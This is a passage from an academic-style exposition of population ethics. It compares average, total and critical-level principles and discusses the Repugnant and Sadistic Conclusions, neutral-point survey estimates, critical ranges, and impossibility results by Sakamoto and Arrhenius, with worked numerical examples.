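If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that person and creates the person at 6, and Alice's average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob creates the three people at 5, because they do more to offset the bad life, and Alice's average is 3.5. Alice therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which has an average of 3.75 for Alice and 5 for Bob.

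Excluding the past might not reduce the number of unaffected beings enough, because most of our choices will make little difference to how many wild animals live in the next century or how well they live. Another reply is to count animals with simpler brains as less than one individual each. A mouse has about 1/2,875 as many cortical neurons as a human. If we treated every past mammal as a mouse and weighted it by that fraction, 660 quadrillion mammals would still count as about 230 trillion individuals.

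Tarsney and Thomas also point out that non-separable principles leave people open to manipulation. They imagine that everyone in our galaxy accepts the average principle and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy accepts the total principle. The two galaxies can exchange messages but cannot otherwise interact. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with bland, short lives and send us proof. Average welfare across both galaxies would then be close to zero, and we would make choices much like those the total principle recommends. We could not manipulate them in this way, because their ranking of what happens in Andromeda doesn't depend on who lives here.

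### Whether the Repugnant Conclusion is inescapable

In 1977 Bill Anglin noticed that the average principle sometimes leads to the Repugnant Conclusion when other people exist. Budolfson and Spears generalize this observation. They propose that a principle implies the Repugnant Conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives and any low positive level of welfare, there is some group of unaffected people, possibly empty, to which it would be better to add enough lives at the low level than to add the excellent lives. They claim that every total, average, variable-value and critical-level principle meets this condition, including the versions that give priority to the worse off. If no plausible principle can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, they argue, we should stop rejecting principles for implying it.

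The claim is correct for the average principle, as the example with more than 9,090 people at 0 shows. The result occurs only if the unaffected people's average welfare is below that of the poorer group, so it does not occur if they are at 2 and the people we might add are at 1. But the condition requires only that some unaffected population produces the result. Someone who finds Parfit's Z repugnant will hardly find this result easier to accept, since the average principle ranks an option in which 101 people have lives barely worth living and everyone else has a neutral life above one that contains ten excellent lives.

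The average principle can also go wrong where the total principle does not. Suppose 100 unaffected people each have welfare −2. Adding ten people at 10 raises the average to about −0.91, but adding a thousand people at 0 raises it to about −0.18. The average principle prefers adding the thousand neutral lives, while the total principle prefers adding the ten excellent ones.

However, the claim fails as stated for a positive critical level. With a critical level of 2, adding people at 1 always lowers the score and adding people at 10 always raises it. Unaffected people cannot change this, because the principle is separable. Budolfson and Spears acknowledge this problem in a note. Their proof assumes that, of two populations with no inequality within them, one that is larger and has higher, positive welfare is better. The critical-level principle violates this assumption when welfare is below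 the critical level. For example, thirty people at 1.5 score −15, which is lower than the −10 scored by ten people at 1.

They solve this by resetting the scale so that zero is at the critical level, as Broome does. The principle then meets the condition, but "low positive welfare" now means welfare just above 2 on the old scale. The result is therefore only the weaker conclusion about lives just above the critical level, and resetting the scale doesn't make those lives any worse.

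Budolfson and Spears also suggest that any large trade of quality for quantity may be what people find repugnant. If so, every principle on which numbers continue to matter has repugnant implications. But this definition seems too broad. With a critical level of 8, enough people at 8.1 outweigh billions at 100. That is a very large trade, but a life at 8.1 is much better than the lives barely worth living that people object to in Z.

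They have a different objection to theories that put higher goods first. Suppose one person enjoys opera, while everyone else has plenty of minor pleasures. If any gain in higher goods takes priority, it would be better to give the opera lover one more minute of opera even if everyone else then had nothing but severe intestinal pain throughout their lives. This is a powerful objection to a strict priority for higher goods, but it doesn't apply to Nebel's version, on which a small advantage in important goods outweighs only a limited amount of other goods.

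Their argument therefore succeeds against the average principle, which loses its main advantage over the total principle once there are enough unaffected people with low enough welfare. It doesn't show that a principle with a positive critical level has the same problem.

### Averaging within a year or a generation

The average principle could exclude ancient Egypt by averaging over only part of history. The obvious way is to count only the people alive at one time, but the principle then favors painlessly killing anyone below the average, as in the earlier example of nine people at 10 and one at 5. Each killing raises the average, and unless everyone left is equally well off, someone is still below it. The principle would therefore favor further killings until only the best-off people remained.

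Grill avoids this by using lifetime welfare in his sum of yearly averages. He counts each person only in their year of birth, because other ways of assigning lives to years bring the problem back.

Suppose we counted each life in every year it lasted, averaged lifetime welfare within each year, and added up the averages. One person lives for 80 years and has a lifetime welfare of 90. Another could live for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 50, or die at 70 with 48. If the second person lives to 80, the average is 70 in each of the 80 years, and the sum is 5,600. If they die at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and then 90 for ten years, and the sum is 5,730. The earlier death is worse for the second person and better for nobody, but it raises the sum by 130. Counting each life in the year of death can also reward dying earlier, because the death moves the person into a different year's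 average.

Under Grill's proposal, the Egyptians no longer affect the value of having a child today, but everyone else born in the same year as the child does. Grill finds this acceptable for future people, whose welfare he thinks we may value collectively. If we arrange a benefit for someone who will be born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people as expected will be born that year, he thinks it plausible that the benefit is worth half as much.

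Tarsney and colleagues reply that the original objection still applies, but to contemporaries. On Grill's proposal, the welfare of Egyptians could make it bad for an ancient Mesoamerican woman to have a child with a good life, even if they lived at the same time as her and she could have known nothing about them. If other species count, a couple might have reason to avoid having a child in a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch, because their happy child would then raise the average by less. Being born at the same time doesn't seem enough to make one life relevant to the value of another.

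Special relativity creates a further difficulty. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two very distant events happened first. They could therefore disagree about which beings in distant galaxies were born in the same year as we were, and so about which outcome is better.

Their most serious objection is that Grill's proposal can count a change as an improvement when it makes everyone worse off. In one example, the same three people exist in both outcomes.

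| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | Two people, at 21 and 31 (average 26) | One person, at 11 | 37 |
| Outcome B | One person, at 30 | Two people, at 10 and 20 (average 15) | 45 |

In B, each person's welfare is 1 lower than in A, and the person who had 21 is born in the second period instead of the first. This person's welfare was below the first period's average but is above the second's, so the move raises both averages. The sum of the averages rises from 37 to 45, though all three people are worse off.

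Grill acknowledges that the timing of births matters on his view, and argues that it is better for every generation to contain mostly good lives than for one generation to do very well and another badly. This may be a reason to accept a small loss for some people so that good lives are spread more evenly over time, but it cannot justify B, where everyone is worse off. He also limits averaging to future lives with positive welfare, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because the three people could all be future people with good lives. One could deny that the same person could have been born in a different period, but then B would replace the person at welfare 21 with someone else at 20 and make the other two worse off, which is hardly easier to accept.

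Tarsney and colleagues argue that the problem affects every principle between the average and the total that divides people into groups and adds up the groups' averages. The average principle puts everyone in one group and the total principle puts each person in their own group, so under either, nobody can raise the score by changing groups. With any division in between, the score can rise when a person moves from a group where they are below average to one where they are above it, even though nobody is better off.

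## Where to set zero and the critical level

So far we have taken the welfare numbers as given. To apply the principles to real lives, we have to decide which lives are at zero and, for the critical-level principle, how far above zero a life must be for adding it to be an improvement.

### What each principle needs from the scale

Suppose we compare ten people at 8 with twenty people at 5, then decide that we put zero in the wrong place. Lives we had marked as 3 are really neutral, so we subtract 3 from every figure.

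| Principle and scale | Ten people | Twenty people | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, original scale | 80 | 100 | Twenty people |
| Total, zero moved up by 3 | 50 | 40 | Ten people |
| Critical level of 3, original scale | 50 | 40 | Ten people |
| Average, original scale | 8 | 5 | Ten people |
| Average, zero moved up by 3 | 5 | 2 | Ten people |

As in the earlier comparison of A and B, moving zero reverses the total principle's ranking but not the average principle's.

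All three principles have two requirements, which Thornley describes in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. First, differences in welfare must have meaningful sizes, so that the gap between Ada's life as an artist and her life as a baker can be twice the gap between her life as a baker and her life as a consultant. Second, we must be able to say whether Ada's life as an artist would be better than Bob's as a baker. The average principle needs nothing more, just as we can tell which of two cities is warmer on average in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. The other two also need a fixed point on the scale, which is zero for the total principle and the critical level for the critical-level principle.

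The second and third rows of the table contain the same numbers because moving zero up by 3 and setting a critical level of 3 both subtract 3 for each person. But they mean different things for a person at 2 on the original scale. If zero belongs at 3, this person's life is bad for them, and hardly anyone would deny that adding it makes things worse. If zero stays where it was and the critical level is 3, the person has a life worth living, but the principle still counts adding them as a loss. Only the second view leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Someone who prefers the ten people at 8 should therefore say whether they are making a claim about how good certain lives are or about the value of adding them.

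We don't always need to know the exact critical level to rank two populations. The twenty people have 20 more units of welfare in total than the ten, which is 2 units for each of the ten extra people. The larger population is therefore better if the critical level is below 2 and worse if it is above 2. Someone who is sure that the critical level is at least 3 can conclude that the smaller population is better.

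### What makes a life neutral

Blackorby and colleagues define a neutral life as one that is as good as a life with no experiences. Thornley reports that Broome instead defines it as a life constantly at a neutral level of welfare, while Arrhenius defines it as a life that contains nothing good or bad for the person. Others compare a life with never having existed.

If only experiences can be good or bad for people, the first three definitions pick out equally good lives, but otherwise they may not. Suppose a friend's betrayal is bad for you even if you never find out. Someone who is never conscious could still be betrayed, so a life without experiences could be worse than a life with nothing good or bad in it. Broome's definition also assumes that we already know what a neutral moment is like, which is no easier to say than what a neutral life is like.

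Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) point out in *The structure of critical sets* that their mathematical results are the same whichever definition we use. That is true of the formal theory generally, but we can't tell from any of these definitions how far above zero an ordinary life is.

### Where people put the neutral point

Some researchers have tried to find out by asking people. They look for the "neutral point", at which living is no better or worse than not living, on the 0-to-10 scales that surveys use to measure life satisfaction.

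In a pilot study of 128 people in the UK, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023, *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*) asked where people would put themselves if they were just as satisfied as dissatisfied with their lives. The average answer was 5.30, and 69.5% chose 5. They also asked 79 of the participants at what level their lives would no longer be worth living for them, ignoring any effects on others. The average was 1.26, and 48.1% chose 0. Most participants evidently think that a life can be quite unsatisfying and still worth living.

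Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collect eight estimates, including these two.

| Question | Sample | Average answer, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At what point on a ladder is life worse than dying? | 70 people, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| At what level of satisfaction would life stop being worth living? | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| How much length of life would you trade for quality? | 75, UK | 2.00 |
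| Which policy is better at saving people from dying? | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| At what level would you rather be alive than dead? | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Which policy is better at saving people from non-existence? | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Where are you if equally satisfied and dissatisfied? | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year? | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

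The mean of the eight estimates is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. But the estimates fall into two groups, with nothing between 2.54 and 5.30, so the mean mostly reflects how many surveys asked each kind of question. Most samples are small, and five estimates come from unpublished surveys. One of these surveys, with 75 participants, is the source of the neutral point of 2 that the UK Treasury's guidance cites. Larger samples are possible, since the German Socio-Economic Panel (2022), a long-running household survey, included a question about when people would rate their own lives as "not worth living".

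The answers may not refer to the same scale. The survey in Ghana and Kenya used a ladder, while others asked about satisfaction or about a mixture of pleasure, pain and happiness. According to *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025), ladder and life-satisfaction questions produce different distributions of answers and different country rankings. People also interpret the ends of a scale differently. In Samuelsson and colleagues' pilot, 34.4% took 10 to mean the most satisfied any human could be, while 42.2% took it to mean the most satisfied they themselves could become. A 6 from someone in the first group may describe a better life than a 6 from someone in the second.

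Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Dupret and Plant note that a neutral point of 5 fits the middle of the scale but implies that it would be bad to extend the lives of the many people who report less than 5. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life on the scale could be bad, not even one of constant agony. Any number in between looks arbitrary. They suggest that the answer may depend on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, the neutral point is plausibly 5, where people are neither happy nor unhappy. If it is satisfaction with one's life, perhaps people can decide for themselves where the neutral point lies. The two answers could be compatible if people expect that a life at 2 for satisfaction would be about neutral for happiness.

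The choice of neutral point matters a great deal when we turn yearly scores into lifetime welfare. If we add up how far each year is above or below the neutral point, someone who lives for 80 years at a score of 4 has a lifetime welfare of 160 with a neutral point of 2, and −80 with a neutral point of 5. Under the total principle, adding this person is an improvement in the first case and a loss in the second.

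The average principle also has this problem. It needs no zero for lifetime welfare, but we need a neutral point for each year before we can average over lives of different lengths. For example, whether 80 years at welfare level 6 are better than 60 years at level 7 depends on the neutral point. If it is 2, the longer life is better, by 320 to 300. If it is 5, the shorter life is better, by 120 to 80.

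Most of these surveys also probably don't measure the zero that population ethics needs. People who are asked whether life is still worth living may think about unfinished projects or a fear of death, which are reasons to continue a life that has already begun. A whole life could be worse than neutral even if the person always had reason to continue it. The surveys are better evidence about when people want to stay alive than about which lives are worth starting.

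### Choosing a single critical level

Even if we knew where zero was, we would still have to choose a critical level. A low level brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, while a high one implies that adding people with good lives can make the outcome worse. With a critical level of 6, for example, the twenty people at 5 score −20, so the principle implies that it would have been better if nobody had ever lived.

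Thornley argues that no choice of level avoids this dilemma. Imagine two lives that differ only in that the second has slightly less pleasure, about a gumdrop's worth, and slightly more pain, about a hangnail's worth. If the first is just above the critical level and the second is just below it, then enough lives of the first kind are better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the second kind are worse than any population of awful lives. The second claim is hard to believe if both lives are very good, and the first is hard to believe if both are barely worth living. Thornley calls this combination Maximal Repugnance, and it also applies to the total principle, whose critical level is zero.

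The sharp boundary has another odd effect. With a critical level of 2, adding one person at 2.01 is better than adding any number of people at 1.99, because the first raises the score by 0.01 and each of the others lowers it by 0.01. But these could all be long lives, with great joys and terrible losses, that differ only by the pain of a hangnail. It is hard to believe that so small a pain could matter more than any difference in numbers.

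A single critical level also implies that we can rank every pair of populations. Thornley asks us to compare ten wonderful lives with a hundred very good ones. Many people would say that neither population is better, and would still say so if the hundred lives were slightly improved. As with Parfit's doctor and writer, this suggests that we can't compare the two populations precisely.

### Critical ranges

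In 1992 Broome objected that a single critical level is difficult to identify and justify. Blackorby and Donaldson replied that year with a version of their principle that uses a range of levels. One population is at least as good as another of a different size if its critical-level score is at least as high for every level in the range. If each population scores higher at some level in the range, the principle cannot rank them.

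Suppose the range is from 0 to 3. At a level of 0, the ten people at 8 score 80 and the twenty at 5 score 100. At a level of 3, they score 50 and 40. Neither population is ahead throughout the range, so neither is better, and they aren't equally good either. With a range from 0 to 1, the twenty people would be better, since they still lead 80 to 70 at a level of 1. Checking the two ends of the range is enough because the gap between the scores changes at a constant rate as the level rises.

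The range from 0 to 3 also avoids two unwelcome rankings, one from the total principle and one from a critical level of 2. The base population of ten people at 10 is no longer worse than 101 people at 1, because the larger population scores −202 at a level of 3. Adding one person at −1 to the base population is no longer better than adding 100 people at 1, because adding the 100 scores higher at a level of 0.

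In both cases, however, the range only stops us from ranking the populations. The principle still implies what Nebel calls the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, that enough mediocre lives are not worse than any given number of excellent ones, and the Weak Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives is not always worse than adding people with good lives. Anyone confident that A is better than Z will be dissatisfied with a principle that doesn't rank A above Z. Raising the bottom of the range to 3 would make A better than any Z with lives below 3, but the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion would return.

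Broome has a further objection, which Nebel defends. The choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country is hard because it involves different values. Two populations that differ in size seem to contain different amounts of the same value, so it is unclear why we couldn't compare them. A defender could say that each critical level represents a different respect in which a population can be good. Nebel finds this ad hoc, because being better according to one critical level is not a way of being better, just as being better according to some pundit is not a way of being a better president.

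### Unrankable or indeterminate

Philosophers disagree about what a critical range means. Rabinowicz and Qizilbash think that populations like the ten people at 8 and the twenty at 5 are "on a par", a relation Parfit calls "imprecisely equally good".

Broome instead holds that there is one critical level, but that it is indeterminate which level in the range it is. The word "bald" is indeterminate in a similar way, since there is no precise number of hairs at which it stops applying. On this view, it is indeterminate whether the ten people are better than the twenty, though it is true that the ten are either better, worse or equally good.

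The two interpretations agree about every pair of populations that we can definitely rank, but one argument favors parity. A critical level of zero or lower implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and a level above zero implies the Sadistic Conclusion, because some lives worth living are below it. On Broome's view there is a right level, even if it is indeterminate which, so he must accept that at least one of these conclusions is true. If either is enough to make a ranking of populations unacceptable, his ranking is unacceptable whichever level is right.

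This doesn't follow if the populations are on a par. With a range from 0 to 3, it is then false that enough people at 1 are better than the base population, and false that adding bad lives can be better than adding good ones, so the claim that one of these conclusions is true is also false.

The argument is valid, but how much it matters depends on what troubled us. Broome's view never requires us to say of two particular populations that Z is better than A when the lives in Z are within the range, which is enough if that claim was our concern. But if we objected to the overall shape of the ranking, he has only made it indeterminate which unacceptable shape it has. Treating the populations as on a par is better in this respect, though it gives no more help to someone who has to choose between them.

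### When neutral lives cancel gains

Broome's objection that neutrality is greedy also applies to critical ranges, and it covers gains as well as losses. Suppose everyone in the base population gains 0.1 and one more person is added at level 1. With a critical range from 0 to 3, we cannot rank the result above the original.

| | Score at a level of 0 | Score at a level of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 10 | 100 | 70 |
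| Ten people at 10.1 and one at 1 | 102 | 69 |

If the critical level is 3, a newcomer at 1 subtracts 2, while the others gain only 1 between them. They would have to gain more than 2 for the change to be an improvement, and more than 2,000 if there were a thousand newcomers at 1. Enough newcomers at 1 can cancel any gain to the existing people.

Thornley shows that this can make it impossible to rank even a wonderful population against a terrible one. At a critical level of 3, ten people at −10 score −130. If we add 67 people with nothing good or bad in their lives to the base population, its score falls from 70 to −131. The enlarged population is therefore not better than the ten people in misery, although ten of its members have excellent lives and nobody in it has a bad one. Adding 101 people at 1 has the same effect, even if their lives contain some happiness and no suffering.

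Some philosophers, including Rabinowicz, Frick and Gustafsson, accept greediness. Accepting it is reasonable when each person gains 0.1, but much less convincing when greediness prevents us from ranking a population in which everyone's life is neutral or better above one in which everyone is miserable.

Thornley also finds odd boundaries at the ends of a range. If the range runs from 0 to 3, no number of people at 2.99 is better than one person at 3.01, because each person at 2.99 lowers the score when the critical level is 3. This is milder than the boundary at a single critical level of 3, where the one person is better than any number of people at 2.99. But if these lives contain only happiness, in slightly different amounts, it seems that enough people at 2.99 should be better than one at 3.01.

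### The ends of the range

Defenders of ranges have often been careless about where a range ends. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert and colleagues distinguish two rules that earlier authors had treated as equivalent. When two populations differ in size, "critical-band" rules rank one above the other if it is at least as good at every level in the range, while "critical-range" rules require it to be strictly better at every level.

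The critical-band and critical-range rules disagree about adding a person at exactly 3. The addition leaves the score unchanged if the critical level is 3 and raises it at every lower level. It is therefore an improvement on the critical-band rule, while the critical-range rule cannot rank it if the range includes 3. By the same reasoning, adding a person at exactly 0 makes the population worse on the critical-band rule. Someone who thinks that adding a neutral life should make a population neither better nor worse must either use the critical-range rule or start the range below zero.

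The critical levels form an unbroken range. Suppose that adding a person at level 1 and adding one at level 3 both give populations that we can't rank against the original. If adding a person at level 2 made the population better, adding one at level 3 would too, since that person is better off. If adding a person at level 2 made it worse, so would adding one at level 1. So level 2 is also in the range. The range has limits if adding a sufficiently miserable person is bad and adding a sufficiently happy one is good.

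### Requiring a larger margin

In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) describe a broader family of rules. Each rule uses a single critical level but ranks one population above another of a different size only if its score is higher by some margin, which can depend on the difference in size.

If the required margin is proportional to the difference in population size, the result is the familiar range of critical levels. A range from 0 to 3 corresponds to a critical level of 1.5 and a margin of 1.5 for each extra person. With a critical level of 1.5, the ten people at 8 score 65 and the twenty at 5 score 70. The difference of 5 is less than the required margin of 15, so we can't rank the two populations.

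If the margin is instead constant at 4, the twenty people are better, because they are ahead by 5. The range of levels that leave the population unranked runs from −2.5 to 5.5 when we add one person, from 1.1 to 1.9 when we add ten people at the same level, and from 1.46 to 1.54 when we add a hundred. A constant margin might suit someone who thinks that small differences in value are hard to detect and large ones are not. But it brings back the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the score by 50 and so makes the population worse, while adding one person at −2 lowers it by only 3.5 and does not.

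Proportional margins do better on such tests. Bossert and colleagues prove that a critical band can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions without counting the addition of good lives as a loss. To do so, it must start at or below zero and end above it, as the band from 0 to 3 does. This result is modest, because a principle passes these tests by leaving the populations unranked. A band from 0 to 0.01 also passes, although it ranks a large enough population at 0.02 above any population of excellent lives. A band wide enough to block such rankings also gives up many ordinary comparisons.

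Their general condition for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is also too weak, because a critical level of zero with any constant positive margin satisfies it but still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. If the margin is 5, it takes 106 people at a welfare of 1 to beat the base population, only a few more than the total principle requires. At any other positive welfare level, however low, a large enough population will also beat the base population by more than the margin.

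### Ranges and risk

A different kind of objection comes from choices under uncertainty. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) compares two lotteries involving three people, here called Ann, Bob and Cat. Anyone who exists will have the same welfare, say 2.

- **First lottery:** an even chance that all three exist or that only Ann does.
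- **Second lottery:** an even chance that Ann and Bob exist or that Ann and Cat do.

Ann is certain to exist in both lotteries, and Bob and Cat each have an even chance. Since each person's prospects are the same in both lotteries, the lotteries seem equally good. If we raise Ann's welfare to 2.1 in the first lottery, that lottery seems better, because her prospects have improved and nobody else's have changed.

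With a critical range from 0 to 3, however, we can't rank either outcome of the first lottery against either outcome of the second. If the critical level is 0, three people at about 2 have a higher score than two people at 2, and one person at 2.1 has a lower score. If it is 3, both comparisons are reversed. So the first lottery is better even though neither of its outcomes is at least as good as either outcome of the second. Lederman and colleagues propose a principle, Negative Dominance, that rules this out. Together with their other assumptions, it leaves only principles with a single critical level.

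The principle is attractive, since it's strange to prefer a lottery when none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the alternative. But a defender of ranges can reply that the first lottery has a higher expected score at every level in the range, even though the ranking of the individual outcomes depends on the level. The expected scores are 4.1 and 4 at a level of 0, and −1.9 and −2 at a level of 3. If scoring higher at every level makes one population better than another, it's hard to see why it shouldn't also make one lottery better.

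### Imprecision within lives

Critical ranges also seem to put the imprecision in the wrong place. A range never makes two populations of the same size unrankable, because the critical level doesn't affect how they compare. But Thornley thinks we sometimes can't rank even two single lives, such as a turbulent life with great joys and sorrows and a drab one with nothing but muzak and potatoes. Adding ketchup would improve the drab life without making it better than the turbulent one.

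Thornley therefore replaces the range of critical levels with a range of exchange rates between good and bad things. In a simple version, each life has one number for happiness and another for suffering. We give happiness a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, give suffering a weight of 1 minus that, and subtract the weighted suffering from the weighted happiness. One life is better than another only if it is better on every permitted weighting. Suppose one life has 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and another has 10 and 6. If happiness has a weight of 0.4, the first life is better, by 1 to 0.4. If it has a weight of 0.6, the second is better, by 3.6 to 2, so we can't rank them.

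On this view, zero is precise for a life with nothing good or bad in it, and adding such a life doesn't change a population's value. The 67 empty lives therefore cannot cancel a gain, and neither can lives that contain only happiness, which always count as improvements. Only lives that contain some suffering can do so. A life with 9 units each of happiness and suffering is neither good nor bad, and removing a hangnail's worth of suffering doesn't make it good. This seems to explain more naturally why it is hard to say where zero lies for ordinary lives, almost all of which contain both happiness and suffering.

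The view also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because a life is good for a population exactly when it is good for the person. But unlike a critical range, it does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in the simplest cases. In Parfit's Drab Z, where the lives contain a little pleasure and no pain, each life makes the population better, and enough of them are better than any population of wonderful lives. In his Roller-Coaster Z, where people have intense joys and almost as much suffering, the lives may be neither good nor bad, so no number of them need be better than A.

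## Why no principle passes every test

Each of the three principles implies something that most people reject. Philosophers and economists have been looking for a formula that avoids all these implications since the 1980s. They have found several compromises, but they have also proved that the tests conflict with one another.

### The mere addition paradox

Parfit's best-known argument about population size, the mere addition paradox, compares three populations:

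- **A:** the base population of ten people at 10
- **A+:** the same ten people at 10, and ten others at 4
- **B:** the same twenty people as in A+, all at 8

| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| A+ | 140 | 7 | 100 |
| B | 160 | 8 | 120 |

The first step, from A to A+, adds people with lives worth living and leaves everyone else as they were, so A+ seems no worse than A. In the second step, from A+ to B, the ten better-off people lose 2 each and the ten worse-off people gain 4 each. The total and the average both rise, and the inequality disappears, so B seems better than A+. The third step is that if B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is no worse than A.

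The average principle conflicts with the first step, because the average falls from 10 to 7. It ranks B above A+ but below A. The total principle is consistent with every step. So is the critical-level principle in this case, because the added people are above the critical level. If they were at 1 instead of 4, A+ would score only 70, less than A, and the critical-level principle would conflict with the first step.

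Few people would be troubled by B, with its twenty people at 8, but we can repeat the argument from there, adding twenty people at 3.2 and then putting all forty at 6.4. Each round doubles the population, lowers the welfare level by a fifth and raises the total by 60%. After ten rounds there are 10,240 people at about 1.07, and after twenty there are more than ten million at about 0.12. On the total principle, each of these populations is better than the last, and further rounds can bring welfare as close to zero as we like.

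On the critical-level principle, this sequence fails in the fifth round, when the added people would be at about 1.64, below the critical level of 2. We can continue if each round shrinks people's distance above 2 instead of above zero. Starting from A again, we add ten people at 5.2 and then put everyone at 8.4, which is four-fifths as far above 2 as the original ten were. After twenty such rounds, there are more than ten million people at about 2.09. Further rounds bring them closer to 2 but never below it.

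Parfit eventually objected to the argument's second step, saying that populations like A+ and B can be imprecisely equally good. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that "better than" is transitive, so B could be better than A+, and A+ no worse than A, even though B is worse than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* includes denying transitivity among eight responses to the problem.

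Denying transitivity causes practical problems. Suppose the original ten people are slightly better off in A+ than in A, as in Huemer's version of the argument, so that A+ is better than A. Someone who also thinks B is better than A+, and A is better than B, would pay a little to swap A for A+, a little more to swap A+ for B, and a little more to get A back. They would end up back at A with less money. They could avoid this by looking ahead and declining one of the trades, but then they would sometimes have to choose the option they consider worse.

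Arrhenius reports a more general result, which Ng had set out informally in 1989. No ranking can do all three of the following: never count adding good lives as a loss, prefer an equal population to an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare, and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Most people who want to keep the last two conditions give up the first. That might be reasonable if this were the only conflict.

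### A proof that starts from a neutral life

In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, the economist Norihito Sakamoto proves that a conflict remains even if adding good lives can make things worse. The proof assumes transitivity and uses six conditions:

- **No Sadistic Conclusion:** adding people with positive welfare is always at least as good as adding people with negative welfare.
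- **No Repugnant Conclusion:** there is some population of good lives, and some low positive level of welfare, such that no number of people at that level would be better.
- **Continuity:** very small changes in welfare do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking, even when we compare populations of different sizes.
- **Minimal equity:** sharing the same total equally among the same number of people does not make things worse.
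- **Minimal increase:** if everyone is equally well off in two populations of the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.
- **Compensation:** for any population of good lives, some gain to its members is large enough that the gain together with one extra neutral life does not make things worse.

The proof begins with people whose welfare is just above or just below zero. Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion means that adding one person at 0.01 is at least as good as adding 1,090 people at −0.01, and that adding 1,090 people at 0.01 is at least as good as adding one person at −0.01. Both claims remain true if we replace 0.01 with any smaller positive number. By continuity, they are still true at zero, so adding one neutral life is exactly as good as adding 1,090.

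Now take the base population and suppose that a gain of 1 each would compensate for one neutral life. The rest of the argument is arithmetic:

1. Ten people at 11 and one at 0 are at least as good as ten people at 10.
2. Ten people at 11 and 1,090 at 0 are exactly as good as ten people at 11 and one at 0.
3. The larger population has a total of 110. Shared equally among 1,100 people, this gives each of them 0.1, which by minimal equity is no worse.
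4. By minimal increase, 1,100 people at 0.11 are better still.

So 1,100 people at 0.11 are better than ten people at 10. With 109,990 neutral lives instead of 1,090, the equal share falls to 0.001. If a gain of 1 each were not enough compensation, we could start with a gain of 100 or 1,000 and add more neutral lives. The same steps work for any starting population and any low level of welfare, and this general result is the Repugnant Conclusion.

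### What it costs to drop an assumption

The total principle meets every condition except avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. The average and critical-level principles lead to the Sadistic Conclusion, so they can treat one neutral life differently from many. Ten people at 11 and one at 0 have an average of 10, the same as the base population. If there are 1,090 people at 0 instead of one, the average falls to 0.1, and the critical-level score, with a critical level of 2, falls from 88 to −2,090.

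Dropping compensation is one way to avoid both conclusions. Sakamoto constructs such a rule by adding two figures. The first rises with total welfare but never passes a fixed limit. The second is the geometric mean of people's welfare levels (for n people, the nth root of their product), but it is set to zero if anyone is at zero or below. In a simple version, the first figure for a positive total T is T/(1 + T), which is always less than 1. The base population then scores 0.99 + 10 = 10.99. Adding one neutral person reduces the second figure to zero, so the score falls to 0.99.

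No gain to the other ten could make up for this, since the first figure cannot reach 1. A population of one person at 1 scores 1.5. The rule therefore ranks that one life, barely worth living, above a "galactic utopia" in which trillions of people are happy and one person has a neutral life. Sakamoto rejects the rule because of this fragility.

Dropping continuity allows another rule, which compares populations by their negative welfare and uses the positive lives only to break ties. Adding neutral lives does not make a population worse under this rule, but one person at −0.01 outweighs any amount of happiness. A billion people at 100 plus that one person would be worse than a single person at 1.

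The remaining conditions are even harder to give up. Without minimal equity, we could prefer an unequal population to an equal one with the same total, as Theodore Sider's rule does. Minimal increase requires only that a population with everyone at 10 be better than the same population with everyone at 9. A rule that ranked all populations as equally good would violate it while meeting the other five conditions, but it would be useless.

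A critical range does not avoid the proof, because the proof does not assume that we can rank every pair of populations. The first condition requires adding good lives to be at least as good as adding bad ones, but a range leaves some additions of good lives unranked against additions of bad ones. A defender of ranges would have to accept the weaker condition that adding good lives is never *worse* than adding bad ones.

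### Arrhenius's circle

Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 uses neither continuity nor compensation. It concerns three conclusions to avoid: the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and an anti-egalitarian conclusion, that an equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average. Arrhenius shows that a ranking must imply at least one of them if it meets these conditions:

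- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- **Minimal priority:** for some number n, adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living.

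Some invented numbers make the proof easier to follow. Let excellent lives have a welfare level of 100, and lives barely worth living a level of 2 or less. Suppose that a population of ten people at 100 is at least as good as a population of any number of people at 2, and that nine excellent lives are enough for minimal priority.

| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
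| 3,800 people at 1 | 3,800 | 1 | −3,800 |
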